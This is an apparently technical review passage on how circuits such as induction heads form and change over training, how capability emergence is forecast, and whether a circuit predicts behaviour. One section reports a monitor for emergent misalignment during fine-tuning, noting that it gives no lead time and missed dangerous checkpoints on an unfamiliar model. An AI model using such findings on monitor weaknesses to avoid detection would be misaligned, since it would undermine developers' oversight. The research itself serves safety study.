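The evidence on components is harder to interpret. Tigges and colleagues calculated the Jaccard overlap between each checkpoint's circuit and earlier ones, and found that circuits in larger models generally changed less. In a task about gendered pronouns, the components changed substantially even late in training. However, when Méloux and colleagues repeated a search on the same model, the average overlap was only 0.56, so an overlap that low between two checkpoints could be due entirely to variation in the search. To measure turnover,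 a researcher has to run the search at least twice at one checkpoint and show that the overlap between checkpoints is lower than the overlap between those repeated runs.

### Early induction heads and final ones

Xu avoided this problem by testing every head for induction at every checkpoint rather than searching for edges. Two-thirds of the final induction heads passed the test within about the first 2 per cent of training. But the first set of heads to pass had a Jaccard overlap with the final set of only 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

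Judging from Xu's figures, five Pythia heads passed the test at 6.3 billion tokens and three passed at the end of training, with two heads passing both times.

| Head | At 6.3 billion tokens | At 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| L4.H4 | Passes | Passes |
| L7.H1 | Passes | Passes |
| L5.H7 | Passes | Has dropped out |
| Two other heads | Pass | Have dropped out |
| L7.H0 | Does not pass | Passes |

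Two of the three final heads were already in the early set, so recall is 2/3. Six heads appear in at least one of the sets and two appear in both, so the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33. Recall doesn't count the three early heads that later dropped out. A developer at 6.3 billion tokens would have had most of the final heads on the list, but no way to tell them from the rest.

Overlap can be low because the circuit gained heads, lost heads, or both. OLMo 1B lost none, so an overlap of 0.33 with the three final heads means that the circuit started with one head and gained two. OLMoE both lost and gained heads. Its two strongest early heads, L7.H15 and L6.H1, fell from about 160 times the baseline attention to 3 times or less, while L9.H8 rose from 25 to 165 times.

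With so few heads, one borderline case can change the result substantially. L5.H7 in Pythia fell from 164 times the baseline to about 50 times, which was the threshold. If it had stayed just above the threshold, the overlap would have been 3/6 instead of 2/6. Xu found that the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100, so the turnover is real, but the estimate of its size is imprecise. Each model also comes from a single training run. When Xu trained a smaller model six times from different random starting points, it learned the same task with different heads each time.

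By contrast, no head that became an attention sink ever stopped being one, so repeated testing evidently doesn't make heads drop out of every category. The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE.

### What became of the heads that dropped out

A head that no longer passes the test for induction might still contribute to induction. Xu checked this by ablating such heads in the finished models and comparing the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers.

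| Heads ablated | Role at the end of training | Change in induction accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three dropouts | Attention sinks | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B, final circuit | Induction heads | −3.8 |
| OLMoE, L10.H2 | Attention sink | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, L6.H1 | Duplicate-token head | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, L3.H15 | Duplicate-token head | −3.2 |

These changes are large relative to the models' accuracy on Xu's test, which was 4 to 5 per cent. Without L6.H1, OLMoE lost about two-thirds of its correct answers.

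The heads that became sinks no longer mattered, although in Pythia, ablating the same three heads when the circuit first formed had lowered accuracy by 10.2 points. L6.H1 still mattered, but its induction score had fallen to the baseline because it now attended to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after that copy. L3.H15 had been a duplicate-token head throughout training and never passed the induction test, but removing it did as much damage as removing L6.H1.

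Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier copy of a token is a step in induction, so L6.H1 changed roles within the circuit. This is plausible, but the ablations show only that the duplicate-token heads matter, not what they contribute. In the simplest account of induction, a previous-token head and an induction head do all the matching, without duplicate-token heads. Path patching from the duplicate-token heads to the remaining induction heads would test Xu's explanation directly.

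The evidence also comes from few heads. Induction heads turned into duplicate-token heads only in OLMoE, and Xu compared each result with only four to eight random sets. Still, a test based on attention can include heads that are about to leave the circuit and miss others that are still part of it. If the test no longer flags a head, researchers should ablate the head before concluding that it has left the circuit.

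### Heads that take on a new function

Tracking a fixed head can also mislead because its function changes. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task a prompt demonstrates. For example, a prompt might give ten pairs of opposites and then a new word. To score a head, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts. The score is how much the replacement raises the probability of the right answer.

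Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 (2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads around step 16,000 (34 billion tokens). Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had earlier scored as highly on induction as the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that made the opposite change.

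They offer two explanations. Learning induction may help a head develop the more effective mechanism, after which it stops doing induction. Alternatively, the head may still do induction but score lower on it because it now does something else as well. They favour the first explanation, because ablating function-vector heads that score low on induction still does a lot of damage. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction can't be a necessary first step for every head. Removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form would be a better test than observing the order in which the two appear.

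Whether induction heads or function-vector heads seem to matter more depends on how researchers measure in-context learning. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads hurt accuracy on few-shot tasks about as little as ablating random heads. But induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models when in-context learning was measured as Olsson and colleagues did, by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. "In-context learning" can therefore refer to two functions with different circuits, so researchers have to use the same measure throughout training.

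The same kind of change occurs on a larger scale in factual recall. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, studied OLMo-7B at 40 checkpoints and at the end of training, using 160 facts such as "Canada has the capital city of Ottawa". For each predicted token, they traced the largest contributions back through the network and classified the heads by where they contributed. General heads contributed throughout the sentence, entity heads mainly at the subject and answer, relation heads at the answers for one type of fact, such as capitals, and answer-specific heads at the answer to a single fact.

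The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads were the most stable, with a 95 per cent chance of keeping their role from one checkpoint to the next, about 21 billion tokens later. The chance was 72 per cent for relation heads and 48 per cent for answer-specific heads, which were most likely to become inactive if they changed. If these chances stayed constant, half of the general heads would keep their role without interruption for about 280 billion tokens.

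Hakimi and colleagues also report that answer-specific heads had an overlap of only 0.2 between the finished model, at 2.7 trillion tokens, and the checkpoint just before it, at 838 billion. Because the two are so far apart in training, the low overlap need not mean fast turnover. The classification is also noisy for these heads, because it depends on the few tokens of one answer. It was also made by tracing contributions rather than by ablation, so a head that changed category may not have changed its causal effect.

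MLP blocks were steadier than heads, but Hakimi and colleagues caution that this may be due to the method. OLMo-7B has only 32 MLP blocks, each containing many neurons, so a block can look general even if its neurons are specialised and changing.

### Neurons that outlast the heads

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied subject–verb agreement at the level of individual neurons, in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". It used Pythia 1B and ten training runs of Pythia 410M. Pythia 1B chose the right verb for 99 per cent of sentence pairs by step 2,000, less than 2 per cent of the way through, and for 95 per cent at the end of training.

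Meanwhile, the circuit changed considerably. Early on, heads L15.H7 and L15.H2 carried the subject's number (singular or plural) to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, L13.H7 had become the most important head, and it remained so. The three leading heads also differed between step 2,000 and the end of training in every Pythia 410M run.

Many of the neurons persisted. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues estimated how many neurons at the subject's position they needed to account for at least half of the effect on agreement. In Pythia 1B, they needed 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 had been among the 42, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end of training.

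Yao and colleagues tested how the neurons and heads were connected by altering a neuron twice, once normally and once while blocking the change from passing through a particular head. Any effect that disappeared the second time must have gone through that head. Neurons that at first acted mainly through L15.H7 gradually came to act through L13.H7. Much of the old circuit therefore remained but acted through a different head, although comparing heads alone would have suggested that a new circuit had replaced it.

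These results complicate the argument in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) that if the parts of a circuit keep changing, a scientific theory should describe the mechanism at a level that stays constant rather than name particular neurons. This is right for a theory meant to cover many models. But stability depends on the type of component, and in this circuit the neurons were more stable than the heads. A developer who wants to alter or monitor one model also needs to know which components to act on, even if another training run would produce different ones.

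A model's accuracy can stay steady while the number of heads doing the task changes greatly. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 56 checkpoints from ten training runs of Pythia 160M. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a prompt that had a different right answer. A set was sufficient if this made the model switch to the other answer on more than, say, 90 per cent of prompts. By the end of training, all ten runs were at least 91 per cent accurate at indirect object identification. Two runs needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

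The number also changed within runs. Across four tasks, He, Wu and colleagues compared successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points. In 106 of 161 cases, the size of the smallest sufficient set changed for at least one of three thresholds. Some of these changes may be trivial, since a head that goes from 90.5 to 89.5 per cent crosses the threshold without changing much, but others are not. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 onwards, while the share of prompts on which the best single head was sufficient fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent. That share is more informative than the size of the circuit because it doesn't jump at a threshold.

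### What to track and when to search again

The right quantity to track depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Purpose | What to track | When to choose components again |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning of an ability | Combined effect of all heads that pass a test for the function | At every checkpoint |
| Finding out when a finished circuit's parts formed | The finished circuit's components, traced backwards | Never, though earlier contributors will be missing |
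| Altering or monitoring part of a model | A list of components, confirmed by ablation | After any further training |
| Applying a finding to another model or run | The steps of the algorithm | In each new model |

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses backward tracing, selecting one head in the finished Pythia 160M and measuring it at earlier checkpoints. At step 2,000, when the model performed worst on the task, the head gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to its eventual target. At step 3,000, as the model recovered, the head gave that target 85 per cent.

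This example shows why checkpoints need to be close together. Pythia's are 1,000 steps apart at this stage, so nearly all of the head's growth fell between two of them. Saving every 200 steps would have put four more checkpoints in the gap. For a run as long as Pythia's, saving every 200 steps up to step 10,000 and every 1,000 after that would produce about 183 checkpoints, compared with Pythia's 154. This schedule would suit induction and agreement, which form early, but function-vector heads appear later. A developer who doesn't know when an ability will form could save every 200 steps throughout and delete most of the older checkpoints if no measurement has changed.

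Tracking component turnover after a circuit has formed takes fewer checkpoints, but the gap between them must still be shorter than the time a typical component keeps its role. Checkpoints 21 billion tokens apart are close enough to follow OLMo-7B's general heads but not its answer-specific ones.

During the weak stage, when a full circuit search is unreliable, it is safer to test every head for the function and ablate those that pass as a group. Once the behaviour is established, a researcher can keep the old list and check how much of the effect it still covers:

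$$\text{coverage}_t = \frac{E_t(C_{\text{old}})}{E_t(C_{\text{old}} \cup C_{\text{new}})}$$

C_old is the tracked set, C_new contains any other heads that currently pass the test, and E_t is the effect of ablating a set at checkpoint t. If ablating the tracked heads lowers the right answer's logit by 1.8, and ablating both sets lowers it by 2, coverage is 1.8/2, or 90 per cent. If the effect of ablating the tracked heads later falls to 1 while the effect of ablating both sets stays at 2, half of the effect now depends on heads outside the tracked set, and it is time to search again. The test for new heads has to detect those in supporting roles, such as duplicate detection, or coverage will look too high.

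A sudden rise in the training loss is another reason to search again. In two of the Pythia 410M runs that Yao and colleagues studied, the number of neurons needed for agreement had been falling but rose sharply when the loss spiked.

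## Forecasting when a behaviour will arrive

A developer tracking a weak circuit through training will want to know when it will start to affect behaviour. Most of the evidence on early signals is retrospective, but two studies of induction heads make predictions. Aoyama and colleagues calculate when the heads will appear from the training settings alone, and Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts this for individual runs by monitoring a precursor.

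### What a forecast has to include

Under Howe's protocol, a forecasting rule can use only the measurements made so far and may raise one alarm per run. Each alarm gives an interval of training steps in which the behaviour should arrive. Lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the arrival. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the behaviour in which the rule raises an alarm, so measuring it requires runs where the behaviour never arrives. In a blind test, the researcher fixes every threshold before the test runs exist and then scores those runs once.

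Howe reports lead time alongside rank correlation, which measures how well the order of the alarms matches the order of the arrivals. Suppose three runs acquire an ability at steps 6,000, 6,500 and 7,000, and an alarm fires 10 steps before each. The rank correlation is 1, but the lead time is too short for anyone to act.

The researcher also has to define arrival. Howe first defined it as the point at which a run reached half its own maximum score, but switched to fixed levels after one late outlier in a Pythia model distorted the result. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) shows the effect of the definition more clearly in 29 grokking runs. When arrival meant 99 per cent test accuracy, the runs appeared to form two groups, with 20 arriving between steps 2,340 and 4,760 and the other nine between 5,700 and 46,880. The split disappeared at 95 per cent accuracy, because the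 nine late networks had learned the task at a normal time and then fluctuated below 99 per cent for a while.

### A baseline from batch size and context length

Any forecast based on a model's internals should beat one that ignores them. Aoyama and colleagues provide a strong baseline of this kind for induction heads. They varied the batch size B (the number of text sequences in each update of the weights) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence), then fitted an equation to 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters:

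$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size multiplies the number of training tokens needed before induction heads start to form by about 1.55, but cuts the number of updates needed by 23 per cent. Model size made no significant difference to the number of tokens.

For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048. Multiplying the constant, about 574,000, by the other two terms, about 78.8 and 18.1, gives 0.82 billion tokens, or step 390. The unrounded coefficients give 0.86 billion. Howe measured Pythia models at the nearest public checkpoints and found that the best induction head had a prefix-matching score of 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens and 0.93 at 2.1 billion. The heads therefore seem to have formed at least a quarter later than the equation predicts.

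Part of this difference comes from the definitions. Aoyama and colleagues fit three straight segments to the prefix-matching score and take the first bend, where the rise begins. Howe waits until the model predicts repeated random text better by at least 2 nats, which happens partway up the rise. Even within the first study, the prediction for Pythia ranges from 0.68 to 0.95 billion tokens, depending on which of four measures of induction the equation is fitted to.

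Pythia is not an independent test of the equation, because six of the 35 models used to fit it were Pythia models. The reported correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens also makes the equation look more accurate than it is. Both quantities equal a number of updates multiplied by B × C, the number of tokens per update, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. They would therefore tend to rise together even if the equation predicted the number of updates poorly. The equation still did well when Aoyama and colleagues held out a fifth of the models at a time, explaining 77 to 93 per cent of the variance in the number of updates.

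OLMo is a harder test for the equation. Its first generation trained on about 4 million tokens per update, and at context sizes of 4,096 and 2,048 the equation predicts arrival at 1.1 to 1.3 billion tokens. Howe found that the model's advantage on repeated text was only 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens and passed 2 nats by 12 billion. Copying had begun to improve by 8 billion, so some of the gap again comes from how arrival is defined. But the equation also has no term for the learning rate (the size of each training step), which considerably changed the time of arrival in Howe's experiments. Aoyama and colleagues also suspect that the equation may fail at very large context sizes, where finding the right earlier token becomes harder.

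The equation gives a time of arrival even for a model that will never form induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues studied that question separately, with 60 models trained on artificial text. They varied how often a token had already appeared in the passage (P_A) and how often such a token was followed by the same token as before (P_B). Induction heads formed above a boundary at roughly

$$P_B = 0.156\, P_A^{-0.378}$$

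The boundary is at a P_B of about 20 per cent if half of all tokens are repeats, and rises to 37 per cent if only a tenth are. A developer could measure both quantities in the training data beforehand. However, these models process only 64 tokens at a time, so the boundary may differ for longer passages.

### A precursor that forecasts individual runs

Because the equation depends only on the settings, it gives the same answer for every run that shares them. Howe asked whether a precursor could predict the remaining variation between those runs. The experiment used 30 two-layer transformers trained with identical settings but different random starting points. Their artificial language contained passages that repeated earlier text at varying distances, so the models couldn't succeed just by looking back a fixed number of tokens.

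The models acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe set an alarm to trigger when the best first-layer head's attention to the previous token reached 0.10. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before induction, or about 15 per cent of the time to arrival, and the rank correlation between the two times was 0.977. A forecast that ignored the models' internals would need an interval of 1,750 steps to cover all 30 runs. Predicting that induction will arrive 975 steps after the alarm, within 150 steps either way, covers them with an interval of 300 steps.

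Howe also chose the best possible threshold on the training loss with hindsight, and it had the same rank correlation. But its median lead was 50 steps, and in at least one run the loss crossed it 25 steps too late, so the loss detected the jump as it happened. The models also improved slightly at copying before the jump, but when they improved was almost unrelated to when the behaviour arrived (a rank correlation of −0.03).

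Howe set the margin of error by split-conformal calibration, which measures the forecast's errors on one group of runs and uses them to choose a margin that should cover a given share of new runs, here 90 per cent. With 15 calibration runs, the standard formula sets the margin to the largest error. All 15 remaining runs fell inside their intervals, which is encouraging, but this would happen about one time in 20 even if the true coverage were 82 per cent.

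Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new configurations.

| What changed | Arrivals inside the interval | Median lead (steps) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wider model and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 988 | 0 of 3 |

These are the strongest forecasting results for any circuit discussed here, but they come from one researcher and concern one ability in very small models. The researcher recorded the predictions in a public code repository rather than with an outside registry.

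### Runs in which the ability never arrives

To measure false alarms, Howe trained models in settings where induction could not develop. Ten runs used the same language without any repetition, so induction had no use, and five used one-layer models, which cannot form the circuit. The precursor raised no alarms in any of the 15 runs. Previous-token heads did not form in the runs without repetition, although Howe had expected them to. The next token in this language depended only on the current one, so attending to the previous token brought no benefit.

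In real language, however, the previous token often helps to predict the next one. Howe therefore designed a language in which the previous token carried one bit of information about the next token, and again trained ten models that could not develop induction. The precursor raised a false alarm in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400.

Howe's remedy was to require both the previous-token score and a slight improvement in copying at the same evaluation. Neither was reliable alone, since the copying signal also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs. Together they produced no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten other runs where induction did arrive, they ranked the arrivals in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The drawback is that the alarm now depends on a trace of the behaviour itself. For a hazardous ability, the developer would need a test sensitive enough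 to detect that trace.

Across all the experiments, the appropriate version of the alarm produced no false alarms in 33 manufactured runs. A true false-alarm rate of 8.7 per cent would still give this result one time in 20 (0.913³³ ≈ 0.05). For the ten runs in the harder language alone, the corresponding rate is 26 per cent. Such rates matter when the ability is rare. If 5 of every 100 runs would develop a hazardous ability and the alarm caught all of them, a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent would add eight or nine false alarms from the other 95, so most alarms would be false.

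### When training runs faster or slower

The 975-step rule worked on the two new configurations because neither changed the overall pace of training much. Howe found that halving the learning rate multiplied the gap between the alarm and the behaviour's arrival by 2.27, and halving the batch size multiplied it by 2.35.

The ratio between the two times was much steadier. Over 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3 per cent of the time to arrival, with a range from 73.9 to 89.8 per cent. Howe turned that range into a new rule:

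$$1.11\, t_{\text{alarm}} \le t_{\text{arrival}} \le 1.36\, t_{\text{alarm}}$$

An alarm at step 5,000 therefore gives a forecast that the behaviour will arrive between steps 5,550 and 6,800. In a blind test at a new learning rate, the behaviour arrived within the forecast interval in all five runs, with ratios between 1.16 and 1.23.

The proportional rule is more general but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval of about 1,375 steps, which is hardly better than the 1,750-step interval that covers all 30 original runs without using an alarm. The rule is more useful when the developer has no earlier runs at the same settings.

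Some of this regularity is expected. In the product model of gradual growth, halving the learning rate doubles both the time to each milestone and the length of the run, so each milestone stays at the same fraction of the run. This scaling doesn't explain why the fraction is similar across languages and batch sizes. Howe suggests that circuits compete with other learnable patterns for each update, but has not tested this.

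### The precursor in public models

Howe also looked for the precursor in models trained by others. In five Pythia models, the previous-token score had already reached 0.37 at 1.07 billion tokens, while induction was still close to zero. In OLMo-2, the score was 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, and repetition did not yet help the model at all. Induction was present at the next checkpoint compared, at 21 billion tokens. The order was the same in the first OLMo generation, where the score was 0.43 at 8 billion tokens and induction was present by 12 billion.

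The order therefore holds in three families of language models, but these checkpoints can't test the forecast. All five Pythia models acquired induction between the same two checkpoints, so there is no visible difference between runs to predict. The gap in OLMo-2 is so wide that almost any ratio between alarm and arrival would fit.

### Forecasts of grokking

Before turning to language models, Howe tested forecasting rules on 466 grokking runs of transformers learning modular arithmetic and simple networks classifying handwritten digits. In some runs, interventions changed how long generalisation took by up to a factor of about 100.

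A rule that combined several internal measures at first gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, or 60 per cent of the delay, without false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. Howe then tested it on digit-classifying networks in which an intervention held the total weight size at a set value. The rule failed because the intervention had disturbed the measures used to screen out false alarms. A simpler probe of the networks' representations still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, but was more prone to false alarms on runs that only looked promising. Combining the probe with a range of viable weight sizes, taken from earlier experiments instead of fitted to these runs, restored a warning of 12,400 steps.

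Other attempts could not be fixed this way. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work for digits, and vice versa. In one set of arithmetic runs, no rule could keep false alarms below 5 per cent, because blocked networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did just before generalising. Howe also tried a spectral signal that needed no labels. It initially gave 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms on new blocked runs and turned out to detect mainly the intervention. The spectral heat capacity of Hennick and Corlouer has not yet been tested in this way.

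Several other groups report long leads for grokking, with similar gaps in the evidence:

- *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) gives an average warning of 12,370 steps over ten runs. It counts from the first prediction within 20 per cent of the true time, and nobody watching the run could know which prediction that was. The threshold also changed from 0.609 to 0.655 on a different task.
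- *ILDR* (2026) measures how far a network separates different classes of input compared with the spread inside each class. The signal came 950 steps before grokking on average and was early in every run. A rival signal was about 2,000 steps early in three runs and 4,000 to 6,500 steps late in four others.
- *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tracks how much the result of training depends on the order of the updates. The signal led in 11 of 13 runs on a task that turns commands into sequences of actions. Twelve of the 13 runs grokked, so there was almost no opportunity for a false alarm.

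The last of these also fits a formula for the lead, 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the step at which grokking occurs. When t exceeds about 39,000, the formula gives a lead longer than t, which would put the alarm before the start of training. The slowest runs took about 115,000 steps, so the formula fails within the range of the experiment.

### Accurate monitoring without advance warning

A monitor can classify checkpoints almost perfectly and still give no warning. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave more widely. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured, every 10 steps, how far the average activation had moved along seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They used these measurements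 to estimate the rate of misaligned answers.

The monitor classified 98 per cent of 468 checkpoints correctly and raised no alarms in the 12 runs that stayed safe. But in the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the behaviour appeared in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four, so the median lead time was zero.

This is understandable, because the seven directions measure something close to the misbehaviour itself, whereas a previous-token head must exist before induction can work. The monitor could still save money by showing when to run slower behavioural tests, though it would need recalibrating for some models. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same kind of monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint before Nghiem and colleagues refitted it to that model, and 16 per cent afterwards.

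### Forecasting by fine-tuning

Developers can also forecast an ability without examining any circuits. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned models that were still at chance on a task. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss, meaning earlier in training, and more fine-tuning data moved that point earlier still. Snell and colleagues described performance as

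$$\text{Perf} = A\,\max\big(E(D) - L,\, 0\big) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Here L is the pretraining loss, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and E is the loss below which the ability appears. The other letters are fitted constants. To forecast the ordinary model, they reduced D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

They fitted the equation to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared its forecasts with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 nats of the true loss. They could forecast success on general-knowledge questions (MMLU) from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed, and on school mathematics (GSM8K) from models trained with 3.9 times less. For common-sense questions and judgements of grammar, the models used only 1.9 and 2.3 times less compute.

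An error of 0.1 nats can be large. Snell and colleagues applied the method to a hard programming test and predicted that the Llama 2 series would begin to succeed at a loss 0.15 nats below that of its 70-billion-parameter model, or at around 325 billion parameters. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of model size over that range, an error of 0.1 nats changes the predicted size by a factor of nearly three.

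This approach needs no precursor and works on complex tasks, which are major advantages over Howe's. It predicts the loss at which an ability will appear rather than the training step, though developers can usually convert the loss to a step because pretraining loss is fairly predictable. It also needs training examples of the ability, which a developer may not want to collect if the ability is hazardous. Larger models were known to learn all four test tasks, so the experiment could not measure false alarms.

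Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning shifts the point at which a behaviour arrives. It might speed up a change already under way, or bring out an ability the model already has. Measuring a known circuit before and after fine-tuning could help distinguish these explanations, and would connect the two kinds of forecast.

### Changing when the circuit arrives

All these forecasts assume that training continues much as before, but a small change in the data can change when a circuit emerges. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) ranked training examples by their estimated influence on particular attention heads in Pythia models. Removing or adding a small fraction of the most influential examples changed when induction heads emerged, while doing the same with random examples had no effect. Highly repetitive text, such as LaTeX and XML, was especially influential.

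In *What Should Data Teach?* (September 2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues used the same ranking method to choose training data while a circuit was forming, focusing on the components that match a token with its earlier occurrences. They ranked examples using two checkpoints of a 350-million-parameter model, one from when this matching was still developing and one from the end of training. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on examples from each ranking. After 1.2 billion tokens, the examples chosen with the earlier checkpoint gave 2.6 per cent lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss) than those chosen with the final one. The earlier checkpoint was therefore a better guide to which data would help the growing circuit, although the comparison used only one run for each ranking.

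A longer experiment moved 1.2 billion tokens of selected examples to the start of a 100-billion-token run, without changing the data as a whole. The model reached the ordinary run's final perplexity after 82 billion tokens. Perplexity was barely falling by then, so although the model needed 18 per cent fewer tokens to reach that level, the final difference was only 0.4 per cent (12.50 against 12.56). There was one run of each kind at this length. In three pairs of shorter runs, the improvement was between 1.0 and 1.6 per cent.

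A developer who saw a hazardous circuit forming could try to slow or prevent its growth by ranking the remaining training data by its influence on that circuit and removing the highest-ranked examples. The results for induction heads make this plausible, but an ability that draws on many kinds of text would be harder to suppress this way.

### What a single large run lacks

Howe's method depends on a known precursor, repeated runs for calibration and blocked runs for measuring false alarms. The developer of a large model normally has none of these. Most hazardous abilities have no known precursor, and developers do not train a frontier model 30 times to measure how much the time at which a behaviour arrives varies.

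Aoyama and colleagues found that model size did not affect when induction heads formed, so small models trained with the same batch size, context size and learning rate as a large model might show when to expect induction heads in the large one. Whether this works for other abilities is unknown, and small models would provide no data on an ability that appears only in large ones.

Blocked runs are also feasible at small scale. A developer could remove the data that an ability requires while keeping the data that makes its precursor useful, as in Howe's harder language. Howe considers a library of such runs the most practical next step. Such a library would be most valuable for abilities whose precursors have many other uses, since those precursors are the most likely to cause false alarms.

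The developer would also have to measure the model often enough. If induction arrives at step 1,000 and the alarm comes 84 per cent of the way there, the developer has only about 160 steps to notice it. Pythia's public checkpoint at step 512 showed the precursor before induction arrived, but checkpoints every 1,000 steps would have missed that stage.

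## Whether a circuit's presence predicts what the model does

A developer who correctly forecasts when a circuit will form can still be wrong about what the model will do. The model may hardly use the circuit or use it only on familiar inputs, or other components may override it. Saying that a model "has" a circuit can therefore mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What can still go wrong |
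|---|---|---|
| The circuit is present | Weights, attention patterns or probes that beat a random or untrained control | The model may not use it |
| The model uses it on these inputs | Ablation or patching on the same inputs | Other components may compensate and hide its role |
| The model will use it on new inputs | Ablation on inputs where rival explanations predict different answers | Nobody may think of the right inputs |
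| The behaviour will appear in deployment | Realistic use, or a record of correct predictions about similar models | The model may behave differently under test |

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the gap between familiar and new inputs. A model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish has to give the doctor a gender. Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form, but every doctor in the test sentences is a man and every man is a doctor. Ablation would show that the model uses the neuron on these sentences, but not whether the neuron responds to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct. To find out, the researcher would need a sentence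 about a female doctor or a male nurse.

### Predicting answers to unseen inputs

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's internals on familiar inputs could predict its answers on unfamiliar ones. Most circuit studies go no further than ablation on familiar inputs.

In Li and colleagues' main task, models judged strings of up to 40 brackets. Under a counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Under a nesting rule, the closing brackets must also never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right. The string "(())" passes both rules, while "))((" passes only the counting rule. Every training string passed both rules or neither, so a model could judge them all correctly with either rule. Li and colleagues then used 1,000 strings that passed only the counting rule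 to find out which rule each model had learned.

They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers, varying the number of heads, the weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on strings like those in training. Of these, 66 accepted all the new strings, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of them, as the nesting rule requires.

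To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked at where each head attended at the end of a familiar string. In "())(()", the third bracket is the only point where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated such points from the rest of the string in at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. But only 68 per cent of the models that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

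The second task was to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead will begin with "Doesn't". Both rules worked on the training sentences because the main auxiliary always came first. Li and colleagues examined 79 models that differed essentially only in their random seeds. In 59 of them, they found a head in the first three layers that attended to the main auxiliary.

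This sign was less informative. Of the models with the head, 76 per cent mostly followed sentence structure on new sentences, and 85 per cent of the models that did so had the head. These percentages work out to about 45 of the 59 models with the head and about 8 of the 20 without it. Predicting the structural rule for every model would have given the right answer about 67 per cent of the time. The improvement may be small because a head that only finds the first auxiliary would pass the same test on the training sentences.

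Li and colleagues also checked the bracket predictions on models they had not used to fit the predictor. Each score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Information used | Familiar training settings | Unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
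| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

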